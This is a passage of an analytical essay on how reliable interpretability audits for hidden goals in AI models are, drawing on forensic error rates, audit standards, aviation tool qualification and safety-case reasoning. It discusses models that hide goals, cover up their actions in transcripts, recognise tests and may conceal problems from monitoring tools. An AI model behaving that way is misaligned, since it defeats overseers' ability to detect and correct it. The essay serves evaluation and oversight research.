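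How much the finding "found no sign of hidden goals" tells us depends on how often the audit misses such goals. Suppose auditors examine 15 models that researchers have trained to have hidden goals, and catch all 15. A procedure that misses 18% of such models would still get a perfect score one time in 20.

When a study finds some errors, the upper bound is the true error rate at which only 5% of such studies would find that many errors or fewer. The FBI study found six errors in 3,628 comparisons, which gives a bound of 1 in 306. At that rate, a study of this size would average about 12 errors, and about one in 20 would find six or fewer. The bound is looser for small experiments. In Marks and colleagues' auditing game, three of four human teams found the hidden aim. If the teams are treated as independent trials, the true failure rate could be as high as 75%.

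These bounds account only for chance, and they assume that the trials are independent and that the test cases resemble real ones. Fifteen auditors examining the same model do not provide 15 independent trials of whether the tool works on other models. Individual readers can also differ from the average. Five of the 169 examiners in the FBI study made all six of the false matches, which is one reason PCAST also recommends regular tests for individual examiners.

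### When an examiner declines to answer

In the Ames Laboratory study, 218 firearm examiners judged cartridge cases. Of their 2,178 recorded answers on cartridge cases fired from different guns, 22 were false matches, 1,421 were correct exclusions and 735 were inconclusive. The false-positive rate depends heavily on how the inconclusive answers are counted.

| Treatment of inconclusive answers | Error rate on different-source pairs |
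|---|---|
| Counted as acceptable answers | 22 of 2,178, or 1.0% |
| Left out, as PCAST does | 22 of 1,443, or 1.5% |
| Counted as errors | 757 of 2,178, or 34.8% |

Itiel Dror and Nicholas Scurich, two psychologists who study forensic judgement, argued in 2020 that "inconclusive" is the wrong answer when a pair of samples contains enough information for a competent examiner to decide. A study that never counts it as wrong lets participants avoid errors by answering "inconclusive" in hard cases. Participants usually know they are being tested, so they may give that answer more often than they would at work, which would make the measured error rate too low.

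Many practitioners reply that some marks contain too little information to support a conclusion, and that counting an inconclusive answer as an error would penalise examiners for appropriate caution. Some laboratories also forbid examiners to exclude a gun of the same make and type just because the finer marks differ.

This reply is right about some samples, but it doesn't fully explain the Ames results. Examiners called 34% of the different-source pairs inconclusive and only 1% of the same-source pairs. Cartridge cases from different guns may be harder to judge, or examiners may have been reluctant to exclude a suspect's gun. A later, larger study by Ames and the FBI reported false-positive rates under 1%, but examiners answered "inconclusive" on more than half of the different-source comparisons. Researchers can reveal the problem by publishing all three counts. They could also ask a separate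 panel to judge in advance which samples contain enough information, and compare the share of inconclusive answers in the study with the share in casework.

A null finding is harder to interpret than any of the examiner's three answers because it can mean either an exclusion or an inconclusive result. "Found no sign of hidden goals" might mean that the search would have revealed a hidden goal and did not, which is like an exclusion. It might also mean that the tool could not have shown whether one existed, which is inconclusive. A developer who reports an inconclusive result as a null finding in effect turns it into an exclusion. Anthropic did keep a middle category for ambiguous signs when it measured test awareness in Claude Mythos Preview.

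### Objections to PCAST

Prosecutors and forensic laboratories objected to the PCAST report within weeks. The American Congress of Forensic Science Laboratories (2016) complained that the report portrayed commonly used disciplines unfavourably. The National District Attorneys Association (2016), which represents 2,500 chief prosecutors, wrote to President Obama to dispute the report's logic. Attorney General Loretta Lynch said the Justice Department would not adopt PCAST's recommendations on which forensic evidence courts should admit.

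In its comments on the report (2016), the FBI agreed that forensic science should meet high standards. But it objected that PCAST had made up its own criteria for validity and had overlooked published studies that seemed to satisfy them. PCAST asked for those studies, and the Justice Department eventually replied that it had none to add. PCAST (2017) responded to its critics in an addendum and kept its main conclusions.

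In a January 2021 statement, the Justice Department denied that comparing patterns by eye is a form of measurement, and so rejected the rules PCAST had borrowed from measurement science. It also denied that black-box studies are the only way to validate a subjective method, or that a single error rate can apply to every laboratory, examiner and case.

The last point has some merit. An average error rate from volunteers in one study may be too high for an expert with a clear print and too low for a novice with a smudged one. But that is a reason to test more examiners on more kinds of sample, not to accept testimony with no error rate. PCAST partly anticipated the problem by asking that examiners be tested individually and that they check whether the print in the case resembles those in the studies. A defendant wrongly matched to a crime scene has the same complaint whether or not the method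 counts as measurement.

A different criticism is that PCAST's own wording is too strong if taken literally. It says that without estimates of accuracy, an examiner's statement that two samples look alike has "no probative value", meaning that it does nothing to show whether they have the same source. But fingerprint examiners were presumably about as accurate the year before the FBI's study as they were during it, so their matches carried real information. Courts had no sound way to tell how much, or to tell fingerprint evidence apart from bite-mark evidence that sounded just as convincing. Similarly, an untested interpretability finding may well be correct, but a release committee cannot work out from the researchers' confidence how far to rely on it.

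PCAST also wanted an agency with no stake in the outcome to judge whether methods are valid, and proposed the National Institute of Standards and Technology. It saw the need for this when the Justice Department circulated a document defending hair comparison. The document relied on studies from the 1970s and 1980s without mentioning that later research had found serious flaws in them.

### Daubert, Rule 702 and AI evidence

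By then, the federal courts had replaced *Frye*. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court made trial judges responsible for checking that scientific testimony is reliable. It named five factors that a judge should ordinarily consider:

- whether anyone can test the method, and whether anyone has
- whether it has been through peer review and publication
- its known or potential error rate
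- whether there are standards that control how people use it
- how widely the relevant scientific community accepts it

General acceptance, which had been the only test under *Frye*, became one of five factors. Many states adopted similar rules, while others kept *Frye* or a version of it.

Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires that the expert's knowledge help the judge or jury, that the testimony rest on sufficient facts, that the methods be reliable, and that the expert have applied them reliably. PCAST designed its two kinds of validity to match the last two requirements.

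Judges did not always enforce the rule. Many courts treated doubts about reliability as a matter of weight, so they let the jury hear the testimony and decide how far to believe it. Furman (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, gives this as the reason for the 2023 amendment. Under the amended rule, the side offering an expert must first show the judge that the testimony more likely than not meets every requirement. Telling jurors to weigh a method carefully does not protect them if they cannot assess it.

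Judges can also admit a method but limit what the expert may claim. In *Abruquah v. State* (2023), Maryland's highest court held that a firearm examiner should not have given the jury an unqualified opinion that bullets came from the defendant's revolver. The studies could support a statement that the marks on the bullets were consistent with that gun. This is a useful precedent for a finding that deserves some weight, but less than its wording suggests.

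Rule 702 governs expert witnesses, so it does not clearly apply when someone offers an AI system's output without an expert. Furman gives the example of a witness who ran a face-recognition program and has no idea how it works. To fill this gap, the advisory committee proposed Rule 707, which would hold such output to the same standards as expert testimony. Under the revised draft of May 2026, the side offering the evidence would ordinarily need an expert to explain how the system reliably produced it, and a judge could accept other proof only in exceptional circumstances.

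Under the draft's explanatory note, a court should usually find a system's methods unreliable if nobody can explain them, but validation studies showing a low error rate could overcome this. PCAST treated subjective human experts in almost the same way. The note also tells judges to consider whether anyone independent of the developer has evaluated the system, and whether the tests resembled the case at hand. An NLA explanation is also the output of an AI system, and a good reconstruction score would not establish either point.

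Rule 707 is not in force and may never be. The committee decided in May not to release its revised draft for comment. In June, the committee above it sent the proposal back for further study, according to a law firm's account, Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. Critics found the original version too broad, and some doubted that a problem existed yet. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that no version could take effect for at least three years. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* has since described officials as "inching toward mothballing" the judiciary's work on AI rules.

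### How far does the comparison with interpretability go?

Forensic examiners and interpretability researchers both interpret ambiguous patterns that most people cannot assess for themselves, and both get little feedback on whether they were right. A developer that releases a model after a null finding may never learn whether the model had a hidden goal, particularly if the goal rarely affects the model's behavior. Interpretability has no equivalent of DNA testing, which made it possible to reopen old cases and show which experts had been wrong.

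What they already know can also bias both kinds of reader. In 2004, the FBI wrongly matched a fingerprint from a terrorist bombing in Madrid to Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon, and detained him. An international committee found that confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already suspects, had contributed to the error. FBI scientists later showed that examiners often change the features they marked in a crime-scene print after seeing a print that appears to match. PCAST therefore wants examiners to finish and document their analysis of the crime-scene print before looking at the print they will compare it with.

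Interpretability teams could easily adopt this rule. A researcher who has just read a transcript in which a model removes traces of its actions will find it easy to accept an explanation that mentions avoiding detection. If another researcher wrote down a conclusion from the tool's output before seeing the transcript, the team would know how much the output showed on its own. The team could also decide before a search which features or phrases would count as signs of a hidden goal.

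PCAST accepts exploratory methods in an investigation, where the police can check a lead, but not in a prosecution. The same distinction applies to interpretability evidence. NLA explanations were used for investigation when they led Anthropic to the faulty training data behind Opus 4.6's Russian replies, whereas a null finding in a safety case is closer to courtroom testimony.

Courts worry chiefly about false positives, which can convict an innocent person, and PCAST's bounds of 1 in 306 and 1 in 18 apply to those. When an audit finds no problem, however, the dangerous mistake is a false negative. Fingerprint examiners made that mistake much more often, wrongly excluding about 7.5% of the same-source pairs in the FBI study. The examiners also just had to compare two given samples, while an auditor has to search a whole model for a problem that nobody has described.

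Interpretability researchers have the great advantage of being able to plant problems in models at will. This makes auditing games a natural counterpart to black-box studies, and AI readers can repeat them thousands of times. But the test cases may be less realistic than forensic ones. A bullet fired into a water tank picks up marks in the same way as one fired in a crime, whereas a quirk that researchers train into a model may leave traces that an accidental one would not, as Szablewski and colleagues' comparison of training methods suggests.

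Forensic validation results also stay useful for longer. Fingerprints have not changed since the FBI's 2011 study of examiners, so its results can still inform a trial today. AI developers release new models every few months, and each one needs a newly trained NLA. An error rate measured on Claude Haiku 3.5 might not hold for Mythos Preview, even if the same people read the explanations. Developers would have to repeat at least part of the validation for each release, or show that error rates stay stable across models.

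Finally, unlike a fingerprint, a model may change its behaviour when it recognises a test. Examiners may also try harder than usual in a black-box study, so researchers can slip test samples into ordinary casework. That is harder to do with a model, because it may detect signs of a test that the auditors overlooked. Reading activations may help, since a model's internal states might be harder to disguise than its answers. To find out, researchers would need to test their tools on models trained to conceal a problem from those tools, because an error rate measured on models that conceal nothing could be far too low for a model that does.

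## What do auditors and safety engineers require before they rely on a tool?

Courts began to ask about forensic error rates only after decades of convictions. Financial auditors, aviation engineers and makers of medical devices follow rules that apply before anyone relies on an expert or a tool. These rules do not bind AI developers, but they address the same problem of having to act on a technical result without being able to check all of it.

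### Enough evidence, and of the right kind

In a financial audit, outside accountants examine a company's records and give an opinion on whether its financial statements are fair. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the standards for audits of public companies in the United States. Its evidence standard, *AS 1105*, requires auditors to obtain evidence that is sufficient, meaning there is enough of it, and appropriate, meaning it is relevant and reliable. Auditors need more evidence as the risk rises.

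Under this standard, more evidence of the same type can't make up for poor quality, so auditors could not treat a concept as well supported just because an NLA's explanations repeat it at several tokens.

Relevance depends partly on which mistake a procedure could reveal. Suppose a company has left a loan out of its accounts. An auditor who checks each debt in the accounts against a contract will confirm that those debts exist but won't find the missing loan. To find it, the auditor has to start from another source, such as the company's bank payments. The PCAOB accordingly lists existence and completeness as separate claims.

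A null finding implies that the search missed nothing. Interpretability researchers can check that a feature they found is real by confirming that it was active or that steering with it changes behaviour, but these checks don't show whether the search missed anything. To learn that, they have to run the search on models known to have hidden goals and measure how often it finds them.

The way auditors select items also limits what they can conclude. If they select only suspicious items, they cannot project the results onto the rest. The SAE search of Claude Mythos Preview's training transcripts selected suspicious cases, so it could find misbehaviour but could not show how common it was. Reviewing a random sample of the unflagged transcripts would help show what the search had missed.

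The PCAOB ranks evidence from a knowledgeable independent source as more reliable than evidence from inside the company, and evidence that auditors obtain directly as more reliable than evidence they obtain indirectly. It also ranks originals above converted copies, whose reliability depends on the controls over the conversion. A paragraph of NLA output in a developer's report ranks low on all three criteria because it comes from the developer, reaches the auditor indirectly, and is an activation converted into English by a tool that sometimes invents details.

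Auditors cannot support a conclusion by questioning the company's staff alone. One stronger procedure is reperformance, in which auditors independently repeat a procedure that the staff performed. For an interpretability finding, they could rerun the tool on the same transcripts and then try other tokens and another layer. METR's review of the Opus 4.6 report relied on documents and written answers and did not include reperformance.

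Auditors also have to do more work when two pieces of evidence conflict. Anthropic faced such a conflict when the activation verbalizer suggested that Mythos Preview was thinking about a grader but the SAE did not. Anthropic leaned towards the verbalizer. An auditor following *AS 1105* would have to perform the procedures needed to resolve the conflict, and then consider whether it affected other conclusions.

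Most other countries base their rules on the International Standards on Auditing (ISAs), and the board that writes them, the IAASB, is revising the one on evidence, ISA 500. *IAASB Proposed International Standards on Audit Evidence & Risk Response* (2026), from Australia's standard-setter, the AUASB, summarises the draft. Auditors would have to evaluate the relevance and reliability of information, rather than only consider them as they do now. The draft lists accuracy, completeness, authenticity, absence of bias and credibility as attributes of reliability. It also treats information as audit evidence only after an auditor has applied audit procedures to it. By that definition, the sentence "found no sign of hidden goals" would not yet be audit evidence when it reaches the auditor. The board aims to finish the revision in late 2027, according to the IAASB's *Summary Work Plan for 2024-2027*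 (2026).

### Relying on somebody else's expert

Auditors often depend on specialists, because few accountants can estimate how much oil is in a field or what a pension plan will cost. The rules are strictest when the specialist works for the company under audit, as a developer's interpretability team does. The comparison is not exact, because the PCAOB's rules on company specialists exclude experts in information technology, which it treats as part of auditing, but the questions auditors ask about a company's specialists also apply well to an interpretability team.

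| What the auditor examines | What this would mean for an interpretability team |
|---|---|
| Knowledge, skill and ability | How often the team has found planted problems in similar models |
| Relationship to the company | Whether managers who want to release the model can influence the team's conclusions |
| Data | Which transcripts, layers and tokens the team examined, and which it left out |
| Assumptions | Why a hidden goal would be active in those transcripts and visible to the tool |
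| Methods | Whether the tool suits the claim, and whether anyone has tested its labels |

The PCAOB's *Considerations for Audit Firms Using the Work of Specialists* (2025), a staff document, gives the example of an engineer who estimates oil reserves for the company that employs her. Much of her pay depends on the company's earnings, and she reports to the chief financial officer. The auditor can still use her work, but needs more persuasive evidence than if she were independent. Less evidence might be enough if the company had set up pay and reporting lines that protected her judgement. An interpretability researcher who holds shares in the developer and reports to the executive in charge of the release is in much the same position, and the developer could use similar safeguards to reduce the problem.

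The auditor must judge whether the specialist's work supports the conclusion, but does not have to repeat the work or check it against every technical standard in the field. The PCAOB's staff acknowledge that specialists' work is often not entirely transparent to auditors, who may lack both full access to it and the skill to evaluate it.

Auditors can also hire their own specialist. Under the PCAOB's *AS 1210*, they should not use one who lacks sufficient knowledge, skill and ability. If the specialist has low objectivity, perhaps because of business ties to the company, auditors must check the work as they would check that of the company's specialist. An AI auditor might face this problem with an outside interpretability expert who used to work for the developer.

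ISA 620, the international standard on the auditor's own experts, only implied that auditors could not use an expert who lacked the necessary competence, capabilities or objectivity. The IAASB's *Basis for Conclusions* (2026) explains that the board decided to prohibit this explicitly, though the prohibition has not yet taken effect. Under New Zealand's version of the standard, the XRB's *ISA (NZ) 620*, an auditor who finds an expert's work adequate may accept the expert's conclusions as evidence.

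None of these rules requires a measured error rate. Auditors judge a specialist's ability by licences, experience and reputation, much the same credentials that PCAST refused to accept in place of error rates. These credentials are easier to defend in established professions that get feedback. Other engineers can compare a petroleum engineer's estimate with the oil the field eventually produces, and her methods with accepted practice. Interpretability researchers have no licensing system, little agreement on methods and almost no feedback on real hidden goals. An auditor who applied the rules conscientiously would therefore learn little from a team's credentials and would have to ask for test results instead.

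Auditors now use AI tools, and the United Kingdom's audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), has published guidance on the risks. Its *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026) separates the risk that a tool's output is deficient from the risk that people misuse sound output. This distinction resembles the one between faithfulness and human usability. In one example, a tool finds and summarises any leases in a set of contracts, and an auditor mistakes the result for a summary of the full contracts. A release committee could make the same mistake with a report on fifty sampled tokens.

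The FRC proposes measures including careful design, certification of tools, staff education and human oversight. Education may help, but it does not show that staff interpret the output correctly. The data scientists Kaur and colleagues observed in 2020 had all received tutorials and still misread the plots. The IAASB plans a guide for spring 2027 on how audit teams should use and oversee AI tools, but its *Technology and the Future of Audit and Assurance* states that the guides in this series will add no new requirements.

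### When a tool replaces a check

DO-178C is the main standard for software on aircraft, and its 2011 companion, DO-330, covers the tools that engineers use to write and check that software. If a tool eliminates, reduces or automates a required process and nobody verifies its output, engineers must qualify the tool, which means producing evidence that it works. That evidence should give at least as much confidence as the process the tool replaces.

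How much evidence auditors and safety engineers need depends on how serious a failure of the aircraft software would be and what damage an error in the tool could do. There are five tool qualification levels (TQLs), and TQL-1 is the most demanding.

| Worst effect of a software failure | Tool could put an error into the software | Tool could miss an error, and its results justify dropping other work | Tool could miss an error, but no other work is dropped |
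|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | TQL-1 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 |
| Hazardous | TQL-2 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 |
| Major | TQL-3 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| Minor | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

At TQL-5, engineers write down what the tool must do in their project and show that it does. At TQL-1, the tool needs roughly the same rigour as the most critical flight software. An interpretability tool that searches for hidden goals cannot put an error into the model, so it belongs in one of the two right-hand columns.

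It matters whether a tool replaces a check or adds to one. In an invented example, a developer has 10,000 transcripts from a pilot, and in 20 of them the model covers up something it has done. Reviewers who read every transcript would notice 80% of the cover-ups, or 16. An SAE search flags a few hundred transcripts, including 12 of the 20 that contain cover-ups.

Suppose first that the tool replaces the full review, so reviewers read only the flagged transcripts. They notice 80% of the 12 cover-ups in those transcripts, or about 10. The tool misses the other eight, so no reviewer sees them. Before making this change, the developer needs to know how many cover-ups the tool misses, and in aviation it would have to qualify the tool. If the developer also cancelled a separate set of behavioural tests because the search found nothing, the tool would move to the middle column, where the most critical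 software requires TQL-4.

If the tool only adds to the full review, reviewers still read every transcript, and a second group independently rereads the flagged ones. Together, the two groups notice 96% of the 12 flagged cover-ups and 80% of the other eight, or about 18 in all. The tool replaces no existing check, so the aviation rules would not require it to be qualified. Even a poor tool would do little harm beyond wasting the second group's time.

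This holds only if the first group keeps reading as carefully as before. If its members know about the tool and start to skim unflagged transcripts, they might notice only half of the cover-ups in them. The total would then fall to between 15 and 16, slightly worse than with no tool. The risk is realistic, since the practitioners in Kaur and colleagues' 2024 experiment spent far less time on their task when they had interpretability tools. A developer that describes a tool as an extra check should therefore measure how well its reviewers work with it.

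Aviation can be lenient towards tools whose worst failure is missing an error, because engineers also review and test the same software in other ways. In a search for hidden goals, the other checks are weaker. The main one is behavioural testing, and METR doubted that such tests would reveal much if the model recognised them. TQL-5 may therefore be too low a standard for an interpretability tool, even one that only adds to other work.

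Still, interpretability teams could usefully adopt the basic requirement of TQL-5. A team would have to write a specification that a test could prove wrong, such as "flags at least 90% of cover-ups in coding transcripts from this model". Anthropic's verbal estimate of what its search of Opus 4.6 would have caught is too vague to test. Aviation engineers also qualify a tool for a particular project and must justify reusing that approval elsewhere. By the same reasoning, a result from one model would not automatically count for the next.

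### Testing the person along with the device

Tool qualification mainly concerns whether the tool's output is right. But an infusion pump can work as designed and still harm a patient if a nurse misreads the screen. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) addresses this problem in its 2016 guidance, *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices*.

Manufacturers first identify critical tasks, the ones that could cause serious harm if a user did them wrongly or not at all. They then test the final design on people who represent its real users, under realistic conditions and with the training that users would normally get. The FDA recommends at least 15 participants from each user group. With few exceptions, participants should not be the manufacturer's own employees. Observers record mistakes and near misses on the critical tasks, then interview participants to find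 out what went wrong.

Critical tasks for users of an interpretability tool would include deciding whether an explanation indicates a concealed aim and whether the written finding gives enough reason to release the model. The developer's researchers, outside auditors and release committee members do different parts of this work, so a test would need at least 45 people across the three groups. To be realistic, the test would include a deadline and a large amount of irrelevant output, and in most cases the model would have nothing wrong with it. The developer's researchers could take part as real users, but they could not stand in for the other groups.

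If each user independently has probability p of running into a problem, the chance that at least one of n users runs into it is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For a problem that affects 10% of users, that chance is 1 − 0.9¹⁵, or about 79%, in a test with 15 people.

| Share of users affected | Chance that a test with 15 users reveals the problem |
|---|---|
| 30% | 99.5% |
| 10% | 79% |
| 5% | 54% |
| 1% | 14% |

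A single mistake can be enough to reveal a design fault, because an interview with the auditor may explain why it happened. For example, an auditor might clear a flawed model because the tool's report left the field for one layer blank, which looked like a clean result, although nobody had run the tool on that layer. The developer can change the report to say "not examined" without knowing how many other auditors would make the same mistake.

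The same test is much less useful for showing that mistakes are rare. A problem that affects one user in ten has a 21% chance of never appearing among 15 people, and even if none of them makes an error, the true error rate could still be about 18%. The FDA does not treat the number of errors in such a test as an estimate of how often they will happen in use. Manufacturers have to examine the cause of each serious error and decide whether a design change would reduce the risk. A developer could use a test of this size to fix the tool's display, then run a larger reader study to measure how often auditors clear a flawed model.

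### What can outside AI evaluators use?

Outside evaluators can run interpretability tools only if the developer gives them access to the model's activations, but Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) report in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that evaluators are often restricted to black-box access. Evaluators also have little time. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week.

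Charnock and colleagues propose three access levels, which combine access to the model, information about it and time.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time | When it might be suitable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Prompts and responses, including versions with fewer safeguards | Minimal, such as the system prompt and a list of safety measures | At least 20 business days | Minor updates or low-risk models |
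| AL2 | Adds fine-tuning and the probabilities of output tokens | Substantial, such as detailed evaluation methods | At least 20 business days | Significant jumps in capability |
| AL3 | Adds full access to activations and gradients | Comprehensive, such as full internal reports and transcripts | More than 20 business days | Major jumps in capability, or when the release depends on the results |

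An evaluator at AL1 or AL2 could read a developer's interpretability findings but could not repeat the work. Charnock and colleagues consider AL3 suitable when a release decision depends on the evaluation. The same reasoning supports giving outside evaluators AL3 when a developer's case for release depends on a null finding from inside the model. As of January 2026, there was no public record of outside evaluators trying this kind of access on a closed model. METR's new arrangement with Anthropic may change that.

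Developers have reason to be cautious about giving evaluators access to activations and gradients, because someone with that access might be able to reconstruct parts of the model and because supervising evaluators takes staff time. One compromise is to let evaluators run their tools through an interface while the weights stay on the developer's servers.

Developers could also give evaluators access to only part of the model. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) notes that evaluators could use SAEs or steering with access to particular layers, while tracing a complete computation requires more access. Access to particular layers would improve on AL2, but it matters who chooses them. At one layer of the Claude Haiku 3.5 variant, the tool failed to show the problem. If a developer offered only a layer like that, the evaluator could wrongly confirm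 that the problem was absent.

Charnock and colleagues expect AL3 to give the most accurate assessments, partly because it lets evaluators use more methods. But more methods do not always lead to better answers, and the most successful tool on AuditBench needed only black-box access. Full access lets evaluators check a developer's interpretability findings, but they also need to know which tools work and how to interpret their output.

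The main frameworks for AI evaluation cover what evaluators should receive in much more detail than how well they can use it. AEF-1 sets minimum operating conditions for outside evaluations, and Charnock and colleagues describe its recommendations on technical access, system prompts, training information and internal test results. The EU code covers access, time and resources, and states that outside evaluators should have suitable expertise. Neither appears to call for evaluators to show that they reach correct conclusions when they use their planned tools on models with known problems. An evaluator could therefore be qualified and have a month with full access to the model's activations without ever having tried the tool on a case with a known answer.

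## How much can an interpretability finding change a safety case's conclusion?

When evaluators try a search on models with known problems, they learn its detection rate, the share of those problems it finds. This rate limits how far a null finding can change a safety case's conclusion. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 5% chance that its model has a hidden goal. If a search that detects 15% of such goals finds nothing, the chance falls only to about 4.3%. If the search detects 90% of them, it falls to about 0.5%. In either case, the developer could truthfully write "found no sign of hidden goals".

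### Where a finding enters the argument

The effect of a finding also depends on its place in the argument. *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) describes Assurance 2.0, a method for building and checking safety cases that makes this place explicit. The developer arranges claims in a tree, with the main safety claim at the top and evidence at the bottom, and gives a written reason for each step. The developer then looks for defeaters, which are specific reasons to doubt a claim, and must either answer each one or record it as a residual doubt and show that the remaining risk is acceptable.

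An interpretability finding can have four places in such a tree.

| Place | Running example | Consequence if the finding is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Main support | The claim that the model has no hidden goal rests on the null finding alone | The claim has no support left |
| One of several supports | The developer also cites behavioural tests and monitoring of real use | The other evidence may still reveal the goal |
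| Answer to a defeater | The model might have behaved well only because it recognised the tests, so researchers suppress its test awareness and test it again | The doubt returns, and the behavioural tests count for less |
| Defeater | A feature for concealment is active while the model reports on its work | The developer spends time on a false lead |

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) argues that a misaligned model may behave well to pass tests, but that the internal processes behind honest and deceptive behaviour should differ. A developer might therefore want interpretability as the main support for a safety case, though the paper says an interpretability evaluation would have to give high confidence before it could form a significant part of one. *Safety Cases* (Clymer et al., 2024) judged the interpretability methods of the time not fine-grained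 enough to justify safety conservatively.

In *Safety cases at AISI* (2024), the UK's AI Security Institute sketched three ways to use interpretability. In two of them, the tool only detects misalignment, and the developer supports its accuracy either with a red team, a group that tries to defeat the tool, or with other evidence. In the running example, a red team could set up an auditing game with copies of the model. In the third, the developer uses interpretability to remove misalignment. This requires a different argument, because the developer must show that the misaligned goal is gone, not just that the tool no longer detects it.

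AISI says people can trust a search that found nothing only if there are positive arguments that the search is reliable. For a red team, these would include evidence that its members are capable and have good incentives. When an interpretability tool finds nothing, a safety case therefore needs a supporting claim, with its own evidence, that the tool and the people interpreting its output are reliable.

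Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), who applied Assurance 2.0 to a safety case about cyberattacks in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, distinguish three types of defeater. Each could apply to the null finding:

- A rebutting defeater is evidence that the claim is false, such as a transcript in which the model pursues a concealed aim.
- An undermining defeater casts doubt on the evidence, for example because the tool sometimes invents details.
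- An undercutting defeater breaks the link between the evidence and the claim. The tool's output might be accurate, but the team might have examined a layer where the goal would not appear.

The lack of a reader study is an undercutting defeater. Even when every explanation is accurate, finding no hidden goal does little to support the claim that the model has none if the readers would not have recognised one.

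### From what was measured to what the developer needs

Assurance 2.0 separates a claim about "something measured" from a claim about "something useful". In the running example, the measured claim is that the reader marked nothing in the sampled explanations as a concealed aim. The useful claim is that the model has no hidden goal. The developer has to justify the step from the first claim to the second.

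Bloomfield and Rushby illustrate the danger of skipping this step with an example from the Second World War, when the US Army Air Force wanted to know where to add armour to its aircraft. The statistician Abraham Wald realised that the engine needed the armour, even though returning planes had 1.73 bullet holes per square foot in the fuselage and only 1.11 in the engine. Planes hit in the engine were less likely to return, and nobody had examined the planes that were shot down. An interpretability team has a similar problem if it judges its tools by the hidden goals it has found, because the goals it missed are not in its records.

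Evidence is weighty in Assurance 2.0 if it would be much more likely when the claim is true than when it is false. One measure, which I. J. Good and Alan Turing used in wartime code-breaking, compares the two probabilities:

weight = log [ P(E | C) / P(E | not C) ]

Here C is the claim that the model has no hidden goal, and E is the null finding. Suppose the search never raises a false alarm, so it always returns a null finding when the model has no hidden goal. When the model does have one, the search returns a null finding with probability 1 − d, where d is the detection rate. The ratio inside the brackets is then 1 / (1 − d), which is about 1.2 for a detection rate of 15% and 10 for a rate of 90%.

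Bloomfield and Rushby recommend using more than one measure, and the example shows why. Keynes's measure uses the ratio of confidence in the claim after the evidence to confidence before it. The developer was already 95% confident, so this ratio can't exceed 1 / 0.95, or about 1.05, even for a perfect search. It correctly reflects how little room the developer's confidence had to rise, but it barely distinguishes a good search from a poor one.

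### The running example in numbers

Imagine 10,000 models like the developer's, of which 500 have a hidden goal. A search that detects 15% of these goals finds 75 and misses 425. It also finds nothing in the 9,500 models that have no such goal. Of the 9,925 models with a null finding, 425 have a hidden goal, which is 4.3%. A search that detects 90% misses only 50, so 50 of 9,550 models with a null finding have a hidden goal, or 0.5%. If p is the chance before the search, the general formula is:

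P(hidden goal | null finding) = p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + 1 − p]

The 15% figure is the upper end of the success rate for AI auditors with NLAs in the game with a Claude Haiku 3.5 variant. The 5% starting chance is an assumption, and the result depends heavily on it. If the starting chance were 20%, one search would lower it to 17.5% and the other to 2.4%.

Detection requires two things to go right. The tool has to show a sign of the goal, and the reader has to recognise it:

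d = P(tool shows a sign) × P(reader recognises the sign, once shown)

Suppose technical tests find that the tool shows a sign in 90% of models with a hidden goal. Without a reader study, the developer does not know how often its readers would recognise the sign. The table gives the result for several possible recognition rates.

| Reader recognises the sign | Tool and reader together detect | Chance of a hidden goal after a null finding |
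|---|---|---|
| 30% | 27% | 3.7% |
| 60% | 54% | 2.4% |
| 80% | 72% | 1.5% |
| 95% | 85.5% | 0.8% |

The developer has a good tool and a null finding, but without a reader study can't tell whether the remaining chance of a hidden goal is 3.7% or 0.8%. If the release committee will accept at most 1%, the tool and reader together have to detect about 81% of hidden goals. With this tool, readers would have to recognise about nine signs in ten.

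A small test could bring the developer close to that limit. A perfect score on 15 independent test models is consistent with a miss rate of up to about 18%. At that miss rate, a null finding would leave a chance of about 0.9%. This assumes that planted goals are as hard to find as real ones.

A null finding could not support a much stricter target by itself. To lower the chance of a hidden goal from 5% to one in ten million, the search could miss only about one hidden goal in 500,000, and auditors would need more than 1.5 million trials without a miss to show that. A safety case with a target of one catastrophe in ten million does not need such a search, because not every hidden goal would lead to a catastrophe. It does need strong evidence from elsewhere, such as proof that the model could not do serious damage.

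### Should developers put numbers on a safety case?

Small doubts can add up across a safety case. Barrett, Fox and colleagues examined a fragment of the cyberattack case with seven parts, all of which had to be true. To be 95% confident in the fragment, they needed 99.3% confidence in each part. If the doubts in a similar case can total at most 5%, and a null finding leaves a 3.7% chance of a hidden goal, the doubts about the other six parts can total at most 1.3 percentage points.

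This calculation is cautious and does not suit every argument. In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) no longer recommend it for general use because it takes almost no account of how an argument's parts relate. For instance, two parts might cover different risks or provide separate evidence about the same risk.

Many practitioners distrust such numbers. In interviews cited by Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 13 of 19 people who work with safety cases had a negative view of quantitative methods, and one had a positive view. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) give historical examples on both sides. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion, officials interpreted the phrase "fair chance" in different ways, which a number would have prevented. Before the Challenger disaster, managers relied on numerical estimates that understated the risk, although engineers had serious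 concerns about the seals in cold weather.

The 3.7% and 0.8% figures depend on a guessed prior of 5%, so they should not be treated as measured risks. The calculation is still useful for comparing improvements. If readers recognise only 30% of signs, raising the tool's rate from 90% to 100% would lower the remaining chance from 3.7% to 3.6%. Keeping the tool at 90% and raising the readers' rate to 95% would lower it from 3.7% to 0.8%. This comparison supports spending money on the readers, whatever the exact prior.

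### Positive and null findings

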